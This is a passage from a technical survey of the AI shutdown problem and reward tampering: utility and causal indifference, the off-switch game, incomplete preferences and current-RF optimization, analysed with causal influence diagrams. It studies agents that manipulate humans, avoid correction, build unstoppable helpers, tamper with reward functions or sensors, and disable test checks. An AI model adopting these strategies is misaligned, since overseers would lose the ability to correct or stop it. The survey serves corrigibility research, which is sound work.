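The graph alone can't establish obedience, vigilance or caution. Obedience depends on the functions behind the arrows, and vigilance and caution depend on both those functions and the human's utility. A graph can only rule out possibilities. For example, if there is no directed path from H to S, only an agent that always shuts down could be obedient.

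Carey and Everitt also define a weaker standard, *shutdown alignment*, under which the agent must shut down when the human would be better off for it, whether or not the human asks. A chatbot could meet this standard by manipulating people into asking for the opposite of what they want and then doing the opposite of what they ask, but it would fail anyone who simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together protect a human who changes their mind. Provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant, the human still does at least as well as they would with the agent off.

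### Paying the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against them. A capable AI would start by seizing the detonator, so this alone achieves little. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful revolt, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator. Armstrong's method takes whatever utility function the AI has and adjusts it in the worlds where the detonation happens, subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of otherwise similar worlds where it doesn't. Making this change doesn't require understanding the function.

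Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button and explain why a fixed reward for shutting down fails. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent. If the reward for shutting down is 8, the agent gains by making a shutdown request less likely. If the reward is 12, the agent gains by provoking a request, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. A reward of 10 works only until circumstances change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery would lose more from a shutdown than the reward makes up for.

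The payment therefore has to follow the agent's prospects. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the normal task and $R^S$ a reward for shutting down properly. *Utility indifference* gives the agent

$$
\text{score}=\begin{cases}R^N & \text{if } H=1\\ R^S+f(d_1) & \text{if } H=0\end{cases}
$$

where the compensation for a first decision $d_1$ is

$$f(d_1)=\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1,d_1]-\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H=0,d_1].$$

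The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without the request, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. If the request comes, the average score is $\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H=0,d_1]+f(d_1)$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1,d_1]$, the average score if the request doesn't come. The average score therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a request, so the agent won't give up any score merely to change that probability. By the time of the second decision, f is a constant, so an agent that has received the request maximises $R^S$ and shuts down.

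The environment diagram has not changed. The agent can still influence the request, and the request still determines which line of the formula applies. The path $D_1 \to H \to$ score is intact, so the graphical criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on H. The arithmetic cancels this incentive, as with the penalty for shifting a recommender user's opinion. If the payment is too low by 1, the agent gains 0.01 for every percentage point by which it reduces the probability of a request.

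Soares and colleagues found a case where the formula works as intended and the agent still interferes with the button. A fair coin is about to land, and $R^N$ is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either watch, which has an expected score of 5, or first build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]$ is 10. On tails, the compensation raises the score to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

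By the test in the previous section, this agent has an instrumental control incentive on the request. Suppose nobody else will touch the button. If the agent keeps its arm but the request takes the value it would have had if the agent had no arm, the average score falls from 10 to 5. So the path that utility indifference leaves in the graph can create an incentive. A coin landing tails is not a catastrophe that might justify an agent in inviting its own shutdown. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after every piece of bad luck to get a human to press it.

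It also matters when the designers calculate the reward for shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a simple version that uses the agent's expected reward, calculated once the agent has reached the point where the button works. An agent that can gain slightly more reward by bypassing that point, perhaps by reusing the button's hardware for something else, will bypass it.

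### Setting the request from outside

The arm pays because the formula *conditions* on H=1, and with the arm in place an unpressed button is evidence of heads. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. *Causal indifference* does so by replacing the observation with an intervention. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

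Under do(H=1) the coin stays fair whether or not there is an arm, so $R^N$ averages 5 either way and the arm gains nothing.

In *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor (2016) describes how to build this into a physical button. A hidden three-sided die determines what the button does. With a tiny probability ε, a mechanism holds the button up, and the agent's score is $R^N$. With the same probability, a mechanism pushes the button down, and the score is $R^S$. Otherwise the button works normally and the score is 0. The agent sees the button but not the die. It has no reason to press or guard the button, because force on the button makes no difference in the only cases where the score isn't fixed at 0. It does have a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is down.

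*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more everyday example. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to customers it takes for adults. It later works behind the bar, where it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Humans check the ID of 1% of the customers whose ID the robot didn't check, and correct its mistakes. The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

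One repair makes the value of a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The other counts drinks only for customers whose ID a human checked, as Taylor's die counts only the cases in which a mechanism moves the button. Both stop the robot from raising the value of a drink by handing out wristbands, but only the second suits an off-switch. Under the first, the agent would respond to the request the human would have made in some default situation, so the human would have no control in the actual one.

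Carey and Everitt use a single objective diagram for utility and causal indifference, which is the shutdown problem without the arrow from the first decision, $D_1$, to H. A hypothetical request that comes from outside replaces H, and the second decision, the shutdown and the reward all take the values they would have under that request. Utility indifference always uses the request "carry on", so before the button is pressed the agent acts as if a shutdown request could never come. Causal indifference uses a mixture of "carry on" and "shut down". Because the diagram has no path from the first decision to the request, the soundness proof rules out an instrumental control incentive on the request for any choice of parameters. Holtman's planning world cuts the diagram in a similar way.

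The shared diagram makes utility indifference look slightly better than it is. The diagram is accurate if H=1 gives no information about anything else that affects the reward. In the coin example, H=1 does give such information, and the agent gains from the kind of influence that the diagram rules out, so a modeller who relied on the diagram would miss the arm.

Taylor's button has the opposite problem. Its diagram, drawn node by node with the die as a chance node, still has a path from the first decision through the button to the score. Force on the button matters for one of the die's three outcomes, and the score depends on the button for the other two. The two links never operate together, so there is no incentive, but an arrow can't show that a link operates only some of the time.

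### The helper that won't stop

The two kinds of indifference have the same objective diagram but can lead to opposite actions. Suppose an agent has to build a helper. An unstoppable helper yields 10, and one that obeys shutdown requests yields 9 because it takes extra engineering. If a request comes and the helper keeps running, $R^S$ is −k. If everything stops, $R^S$ is 0. The choice of helper doesn't affect whether the human makes a request.

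| Helper | Told to carry on | Told to shut down | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unstoppable | 10 | −k | 10 | 10 − k |
| stoppable | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under utility indifference, the agent picks the unstoppable helper however large k is, because the compensation f cancels the penalty. For the unstoppable helper, f is 10 − (−k) = 10 + k, so after a request the agent gets −k + 10 + k = 10. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent won't give up any normal reward to preserve its ability to shut down. Causal indifference doesn't cancel the penalty, so under it the agent picks the stoppable helper whenever k is greater than 1.

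The two are points on one scale. Taylor's score weights worlds where the button stays up by q and worlds where it goes down by 1 − q. The unstoppable helper is then worth 10q − k(1 − q) and the stoppable one 9q, so the agent builds the stoppable helper when k > q/(1 − q). This threshold is 1 at q = ½ and 99 at q = 0.99. As q approaches 1, it grows without limit, which gives the behaviour of utility indifference. Neither q nor k appears in the objective diagram, so a reader can't tell from the diagram alone whether an agent prepares for shutdown.

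### What indifference leaves in place

Taylor's title refers to two problems with the causal version. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. It ignores the cases where the button goes down because somebody pressed it, so it acts as if the button were unrelated to anyone's intentions. Suppose people try to press it one time in ten, and q is ½. The agent then treats "the button goes down although nobody touched it" as having a probability of ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, though this almost never happens. Anyone with ordinary beliefs could sell it bets on that event at a large profit.

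The second problem is more dangerous. If people press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs (Taylor's example). Half of the agent's score comes from worlds in which the button never goes down, including some in which people try these other methods. The agent can therefore gain by manipulating people in advance not to try them.

A more detailed diagram would show this problem. It would have a separate node for the human's *wish* to stop the agent, with one arrow to the button and another to the bombs. Causal indifference cuts the first arrow, but a path still runs from the agent's first decision through the human's wish and the bombs to the reward. The five-variable diagram doesn't show this path because H stands for both the wish and the button.

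Carey and Everitt give an example without bombs in which both kinds of indifference fail. The human is equally likely to want the agent on or off, and asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent a small bonus, but may stop a human who wants a shutdown from asking for one. Both indifferent agents manipulate the human because, with the request fixed from outside, manipulation has no downside for them and they keep the bonus. They then obey whatever request arrives. But when a human who wanted a shutdown fails to ask, the human's utility is −4. This makes the human's average utility −¼, which is worse than the 0 from having the agent off.

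Such an agent is obedient and gains nothing from its influence on the request. But it fails on vigilance because earning the bonus corrupts the request as a side effect, much as the repaired recommender could polarise its users by accident. Removing an incentive to mislead someone doesn't create an incentive to keep them informed, so Carey and Everitt's positive results for both kinds of indifference *assume* that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant.

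Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm without this gap, which maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. Applying the last two directly requires the human's utility function. They concede that anyone with that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. They see the definitions more as a target for approximate methods, such as training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits in front of the human.

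### An agent that wants to know what the request means

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a reason to keep its off-switch working. They use cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where only the human knows the reward that the robot maximises. (Newer papers often say "assistance games", as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains.) The robot has an act in mind. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch; switch itself off; or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

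This time the objective diagram is different. The human's preference is a node with two arrows, one to the human's choice and one to the utility that the robot maximises. The arrow from the robot's decision to the human's choice stays in place. The human's choice is now evidence about the robot's utility, so observing it can be useful to the robot, whereas the hypothetical request in the indifference proposals has no incoming arrows and is not evidence about anything.

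Suppose the robot believes the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows the act's value and chooses correctly, the act goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so the expected value is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

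Now let the human choose wrongly at a rate e. Good acts go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring gives

$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e)-0.4\times 10\,e=6-10e.$$

At e = 0.4 this equals the 2 that the robot gets by acting at once. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the human's choice still depends on their preference, but too weakly to change the robot's decision, because the act is more likely good than bad even after a request to switch off. The value of information of the request is 4 − 10e up to the threshold and zero just above it. The graph's arrows are the same on both sides of the threshold, and the request remains requisite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which they say should not offer its passenger a big red off-switch.

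For a robot whose belief about the act's value V is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they give the incentive to defer in closed form:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(V)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(V) is the probability that the human lets an act of value V go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice follows the act's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Designers can't just raise the robot's uncertainty, σ², because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human.

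Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the human as a decision node. They stress that the robot's reason to listen to the human disappears if the human becomes a chance node whose choice is independent of the act's value, and it is the independence that removes this reason. Carey and Everitt also model the human's request as a chance node, but they can keep the arrow from preference to request, which preserves the robot's reason to listen.

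### When the robot's model of the human is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot has a correct prior about what the human wants. Carey gives an example in which it doesn't. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so it always takes that action. There is a 5% chance that the robot has this error and θ is 1, in which case the human's payoff is −50. This case lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, and no other case is worth more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does.

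Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that the risky action is good and ignores the instruction. Hard-coding the robot's response to the instruction does help. If the human first orders the safe action and then a shutdown, a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one stops at 0, for an average of 0.9. In Carey and Everitt's notation, the hard-coded response resembles an arrow from H to S that the robot's second decision can't block. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the instruction works, it does, and the average is negative again.

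Carey and Everitt add two cases in which an agent can be wrong about how people respond to manipulation. An operator prefers one of three options. In the first case, manipulation shifts the operator's report to the next option, and in the second it leaves the report accurate. A CIRL agent that considers the first case more likely manipulates the operator and corrects for the shift, which gives slightly higher utility than honesty if the agent is right. If the second case is true, the correction turns accurate reports into wrong ones and the average utility is −⅔. An agent that followed the operator's instructions without manipulation would get ⅔ in both cases. The two cases differ only in the function that produces the report, so a single graph represents both.

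Critics of CIRL make a broader objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it can also learn by watching the human. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act on the result.

The diagram expresses the first half of this objection well. If we add the human's preference to the shutdown problem and fix the agent's first decision, the request is requisite as long as the agent can't see the preference. If we then draw an information link from the preference to the second decision, and the agent also sees everything the human sees, the request adds no information. The minimal reduction therefore deletes the link from the request to the decision, so there can be no response incentive on the request.

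Defenders reply that a robot that really has learned the human's preferences *should* ignore a mistaken request. In the example critics usually cite, the robot's prior gives the human's true utility function a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence could lead it to the truth. On this view, a good prior would fix the problem.

That reply defends CIRL as a description of a good assistant, but not as an off-switch. Carey describes a shutdown button as something for use "in the event that all other assurances failed", and a wrong prior is such an event. The diagram can also mislead here. A robot with a bad prior sees only its own estimate of the human's preference. An accurate diagram gives that estimate a separate node, which leaves the request requisite and suggests that the robot will listen to it. But a robot that mistakes its estimate for the true preference chooses as if the two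 nodes were one, and ignores the request. Predicting what it will do therefore requires a diagram of the world as the robot models it.

### What the human doesn't know

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct and the human is perfectly rational, but lets the robot know things the human doesn't. Even then, a robot that plays optimally on the human's behalf sometimes avoids shutdown.

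For example, suppose an act's value is the sum of two numbers. Only the human sees the first, which is +4 or −4 with equal probability. Only the robot sees the second, which is 10 or 0 with equal probability. If the robot always defers, the human expects 5 from the robot's number and so allows every act, for an average value of 5. The robot does better by acting at once when its number is 10 and deferring when it is 0. The human can then infer from deferral that the robot's number is 0, and stops the act if their own number is −4. The average rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, the highest possible even with both numbers known, but half of the time the human has no chance to stop the act.

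Here the graph does show the difference, because it has no information link from the robot's number to the human's choice. If it had that link, always deferring would also reach 6. Letting the robot and the human communicate could provide the link, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* includes cases where limited communication makes the robot defer less.

### Preferences that don't fit in a utility node

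All the agents discussed so far maximise a single number. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. To avoid this, Thornley proposes dropping *completeness*, the condition that for any two outcomes an agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

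Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes of different lengths. For example, a coin-collecting agent of this kind prefers an early shutdown with 4 coins to an early shutdown with 3, but has no preference between either of these and a late shutdown with 9. If it blocked the shutdown button, it would lose a coin whether it shut down early or late, so blocking is worse at either length. Blocking also makes a late shutdown more likely, but the agent doesn't count that as a gain.

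No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the early shutdowns with 3 and 4 coins would both have the same utility as the late shutdown with 9. They would then have the same utility as each other, but the agent prefers 4 coins to 3. A causal influence diagram can still describe this agent's surroundings, but it can't describe the objective, because its utility nodes add up to one number. The definitions of all four incentives in the previous section depend on that number.

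A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that an agent can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than at the start. For example, it might trade an early shutdown with 4 coins for a late shutdown with 9, and then trade that for an early shutdown with 3. One remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Sami Petersen's work on "invulnerable" incomplete preferences addresses this problem, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which grew out of discussions with Petersen, describes his work as a complement to Thornley's approach.

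By 2025 Thornley had shown that, with some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable the different trajectory lengths are. This makes the proposal easier to express in a causal influence diagram, because it is close to causal indifference, which gives fixed weights to "carry on" and "shut down" and ignores how likely the agent's actions make each of them. The choice between observing and intervening matters here too. An agent that scored itself by conditioning on the length, instead of setting it from outside, could again gain by building an arm to press its own button after a bad coin toss.

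## Reward tampering fixes that plan with the current reward function

Off-switch proposals take the agent's task reward as given. But the rule that produces the reward is usually a computer program, and a capable agent may find a way to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes *reward tampering*, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward, from *reward gaming*, in which it exploits a mistake in that process without changing it.

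An agent can tamper in three places. *Reward function tampering* changes the function itself, for instance by rewriting its code. *Input tampering* leaves the function intact but gives it false information, for instance by gluing a picture in front of a camera. *Feedback tampering* influences the people whose judgements train the function.

Tampering and gaming call for different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that a badly specified reward calls for better specification, while tampering calls for an architecture in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for an agent that actually maximises reward. By tampering, such an agent could collect the maximum reward at every time step, instead of only when it satisfies a request. Even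 the prospect of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself and hide its plans.

Milder forms of reward tampering already happen. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents disabled the checks in a test, leaked the correct labels or falsified intermediate results. When an agent also rewrites its own code, later versions inherit such changes, and the damage can build up.

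### A reward function the agent can reach

In the diagram that gives the reward function its own node, let $S_t$ be the state of the rest of the world at time step t, $\Theta_t$ the *implemented* reward function (the one actually running), $A_t$ the agent's action and $R_t$ its reward:

$$R_t=R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

R is a fixed rule that applies whichever function is running to the current state. The main arrows are:

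| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $A_1 \to S_2$ | the action changes the world |
| $A_1 \to \Theta_2$ | the action can change the reward function |
| $\Theta_1 \to \Theta_2$ | the reward function otherwise carries over |
| $S_2 \to R_2$ and $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ | the reward depends on the state and on the function that scores it |
| $S_1 \to A_1$ and $\Theta_1 \to A_1$ | information links |

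The agent can now influence its reward through two kinds of path: the one its designers want it to use, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, and tampering, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The diagram has no node for the reward function the designers intended, so it can't show whether a change to $\Theta_2$ is tampering, an accident or a correction that the user wanted.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

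$$\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area}).$$

At the start, $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ is +1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ is −1, which is what the user wants. But the grid also has a tile for each number, and stepping on a tile flips that number's sign. The map has one diamond and three rocks. An agent that delivers only the diamond gets a reward of 1 per step. If it first flips the sign for rocks and then delivers everything, it gets 4 per step, though the result would score 1 − 3 = −2 under the original function. A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, so it does best by flipping the sign for rocks and delivering everything.

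### Scoring the future with today's function

The usual remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's condition for changing the utility function, which is that the change must be "useful according to the present utility function". Everitt and Hutter call the general idea *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. At time t, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected values of different sums:

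$$\text{standard: }\sum_{k\ge t}R(S_k;\Theta_k)\qquad\text{current-RF: }\sum_{k\ge t}R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

A current-RF agent's objective differs from a standard agent's by one subscript, because it scores every future state with the reward function running now rather than the one that will be running then. In the grid, it scores a goal area full of rocks at −2 however many tiles it steps on, so it gains nothing by stepping on the rock tile. In the objective diagram, the arrows into its future rewards come from $\Theta_1$, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is absent.

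The agent might still gain if $\Theta_1$ were different, so $\Theta_1$ can have value of control. But $\Theta_1$ comes before the agent's first action, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

This only works if the agent has *query access* to the function, so it can find out what reward the function gives a state without visiting that state. Planning ahead isn't enough, because many planning agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent wanders over the rock tile a few times, an accurate predictor will learn that stepping on the tile and then collecting rocks yields high reward, and the agent will start doing it on purpose.

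In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a version of the grid based on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the agent can push the words that state what earns reward. The grid held more rocks than diamonds. A standard learner soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and maximised whichever one matched the current words. It earned less reward than the standard learner but was much better at collecting diamonds.

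### Two agents under one description

"Score the future with the current function" doesn't settle how the agent should predict its own later actions. If the function changes at step 2, the agent will from then on choose its actions to suit the new function. It might spend the morning carrying rocks into the goal area and the afternoon carrying them out. Everitt and Hutter call this *time-inconsistency* (TI), and it gives two versions of current-RF optimization:

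- A *TI-aware* agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is running by then.
- A *TI-unaware* agent plans as if all its later actions will serve the present function.

The TI-aware agent has a new path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $R_3$ is the score that $\Theta_1$ gives to the state at step 3. Normally an arrow into an agent's own later decision only provides it with information. Here the later decision may serve a different objective, so Everitt and Hutter draw each time step as a separate player in a multi-agent diagram. Each player does better by its current objective if the next player pursues that objective too, so it has an incentive to protect the reward function. The path is a graphical version of Stephen Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals.

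The TI-unaware agent has the same environment diagram but a different objective diagram, in which it chooses $A_2$ to maximize reward under $\Theta_1$. Knowing $\Theta_2$ doesn't help it make that choice, so the information link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ is nonrequisite and can be deleted. Deleting it cuts the only remaining path from $\Theta_2$ to a reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on its future reward function, either to change it or to protect it. The name "unaware" is slightly misleading, because the agent may know that its reward function can change but doesn't take this into account when planning.

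The difference shows when the function is wrong and a user wants to fix it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of the grid that includes a user, and in which the intended reward function tells the agent neither to walk around the user nor to visit the reward tile. Suppose the designers want diamonds, but the implemented function counts rocks by mistake. The user is standing in the agent's way and will correct the function as the agent passes. After passing the user, the agent has time to deliver either three rocks or one diamond. If it makes a detour around the user, it has time for only two rocks. (These figures are invented.)

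| Route | What actually follows | TI-aware agent's forecast | TI-unaware agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| past the user | correction, then one diamond | 0 | 3 |
| around the user | no correction, two rocks | 2 | 2 |

Both agents judge their plans by how many rocks they expect to gather, because the current reward function rewards rocks. The TI-aware agent predicts that if the user corrected the function, it would fetch a diamond, which the current function doesn't reward. It therefore walks around the user to avoid the correction and gathers rocks. The TI-unaware agent expects to keep gathering rocks after it passes the user, so it takes the shorter route. The user then corrects the function, and the agent gathers the diamond.

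A standard agent would also make the detour here, because two rocks earn more reward under the old function than one diamond does under the new one. But if four diamonds were within reach, it would seek out the correction. The TI-aware agent would still avoid the user, because its current function gives no reward for diamonds.

The TI-unaware agent does worse when the reward function is correct but an accident could change it. Everitt and Hutter point out that it would walk across the reward tiles if they lay on the shortest route, and then work towards the reversed goal. A TI-aware agent would go around them. Which agent is safer depends on whether the current function is worth protecting and whether the user or an accident is more likely to change it. The diagram has the same arrow into $\Theta_2$ for both kinds of change.

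TI-unaware agents also share a fault with agents under utility indifference. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent rewarded for every diamond can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and that the user will later try to change its reward function, but it starts the process anyway because its current function rewards diamonds without limit. An agent under utility indifference builds the unstoppable helper for much the same reason.

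When people train the reward function while the agent is working, they intend it to change, so an agent that protects its present function is tampering with feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine a grid with an expert, who gives correct feedback, and a fool, who approves of everything. If both chase the agent to give feedback, a TI-aware agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first and changes its reward function, it then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert. A TI-unaware agent neither seeks nor avoids either of them, so what it learns depends on whom it happens to meet. Everitt and Hutter add that designers should make sure correct feedback is much more likely than incorrect feedback. Other remedies, such as counterfactual reward functions, give the agent a reason to seek out good feedback.

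### What the formulas had already separated

These distinctions are older than the diagrams. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three agents by which utility function each uses to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

| Agent (2016 name) | Scores the future with | Expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Closest later name |
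|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the future function | either policy | seeks it | standard agent |
| ignorant | the current function | its current policy | indifferent | TI-unaware |
| realistic | the current function | its future policy | avoids harmful changes | TI-aware |

In one example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Making such a replacement at every step is provably optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent gets the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only changes that keep its later choices optimal by the original utility function.

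Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded that self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent, the one that walks around the user. They judged it favourably because they measured performance by the agent's initial utility function and assumed that this function captured what the designers wanted. They list resistance to correction among the agent's remaining problems.

The distinction between the two current-RF agents came from formulas, not graphs. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues did use graphs in their comparison of safety frameworks, but they drew only one diagram for current-RF optimization. The later pair of diagrams shows why the agents differ. The same path, through the future function and the future action, leads the TI-aware agent both to protect a good function from accidents and to protect a bad one from its user, so a designer can't remove one behaviour by deleting an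 arrow without also removing the other.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements this idea as an add-on to standard learning algorithms. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of both copies with its current estimates of reward and value, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond earns 1 per step and each rock loses 1, until a switch makes rocks appear to be worth 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, but the agent with the add-on did about as well over ten runs as one trained on the true reward.

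This agent predicts how its behaviour would change and judges the change by its present values, so it is effectively TI-aware. It also has the corresponding weakness, as Opryshko and colleagues warn that the method can entrench bad preferences if the initial estimates are wrong. To prevent this, they first train the agent on data without tampering. In five of their seven tasks, optimising a frozen copy of the reward model learned from those data worked as well as training on the true reward. Much of the protection therefore came from having a good reward function from the start.

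### Three missing arrows

The proof that a TI-unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with its future reward function depends on the diagram lacking three arrows. Each missing arrow represents an assumption about the world or the reward function that can be false.

**The reward function is private.** There is no arrow $\Theta_2 \to S_3$, so the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails when others can read the function. Everitt and Hutter mention games between programs that can inspect one another's code, where a program may need to change its reward function to make a good contract. Suppose a trading partner gives five diamonds only to agents whose code rewards them for keeping promises. An agent that wants diamonds then gains by rewriting its function, even if it plans as though the rewrite won't change what it does later.

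**The reward function is uninformative.** This means that no arrow runs into $\Theta_2$ from anything that matters to the agent's score and that the agent can't otherwise see. The condition fails if, for example, a user notices that one of two tunnels is about to collapse and edits the function to penalise entering it. An agent that still plans by the old function can infer from the edit which tunnel is safe. The link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ is then requisite and can no longer be deleted, and the agent may gain by provoking an edit to learn from it.

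**Rewards are state-based.** The current reward function scores states of the world and not later reward functions, so the diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_3$ to the reward that $\Theta_1$ gives at step 3. Designers who worry about accidents might deliberately break this rule by deducting a point whenever the function differs from the original, but the agent would then have a reason to prevent its user's changes too. A penalty for standing on a reward tile follows the rule, because the agent's position is part of the state. Everitt and Hutter suggest such a penalty to make a TI-unaware agent more careful, but leave open whether anyone could write a reliable one for a more complicated world.

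In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues covered these conditions with a single assumption called *modification independence*, which required that neither the agent's beliefs about its environment nor its utility functions depend on its modifications. They described the part about beliefs as mainly technical. The diagram is clearer than the formula here because it draws the conditions as separate arrows, which shows that they concern different parties: other agents who might read the code, users who know more than the agent does, and the designers who write the function.

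### False inputs to an honest function

Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent input tampering, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues note in a footnote about their chess program. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent won't replace its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chessboard program, which could then show a win that never happened.

Writers have often confused the two problems, partly because they use the word *wireheading* for both. In the 2016 paper, it means subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and explicitly excludes self-modification. In *Causal Machine Learning*, it means rewriting the source code of the reward function. A reader told only that a proposal "prevents wireheading" couldn't tell which of these it prevented.

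In a diagram they involve different nodes. Let $\Theta^O_t$ be whatever determines how the state appears to the sensors, such as the condition of a camera, and let $O_t$ be the resulting observation. If the reward function works from observations, tampering uses the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

This path doesn't involve the agent changing the reward function, so holding that function fixed at its current version leaves the path unchanged.

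For this problem, Everitt and Hutter modify the grid so that the agent and its reward function see only the nine squares around the agent. One tile adds a fake diamond to this view, which moves with the agent like a picture taped in front of a camera. The best strategy is to memorise the way to the goal area, return to the tile until fake diamonds fill the view, and then walk to the goal without being able to see the grid. They also mention a real case in which an agent that was meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to a human to be holding it.

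If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, covering the camera also stops the agent from seeing where it is going. The diagram represents the agent's reliance on the camera with information links from the observations to its later actions. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can completely falsify the reward function's input without losing any of its own view.

### Rewards based on beliefs

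Hibbard proposes applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. Everitt and Hutter call the resulting rewards *model-based rewards*, though "belief-based" is more descriptive. When the agent compares plans, it predicts the states they lead to and adds up $R(S_k)$ instead of $R(O_k)$. If it considers taping diamonds to the camera, it predicts a goal area with no diamonds and scores the plan at zero.

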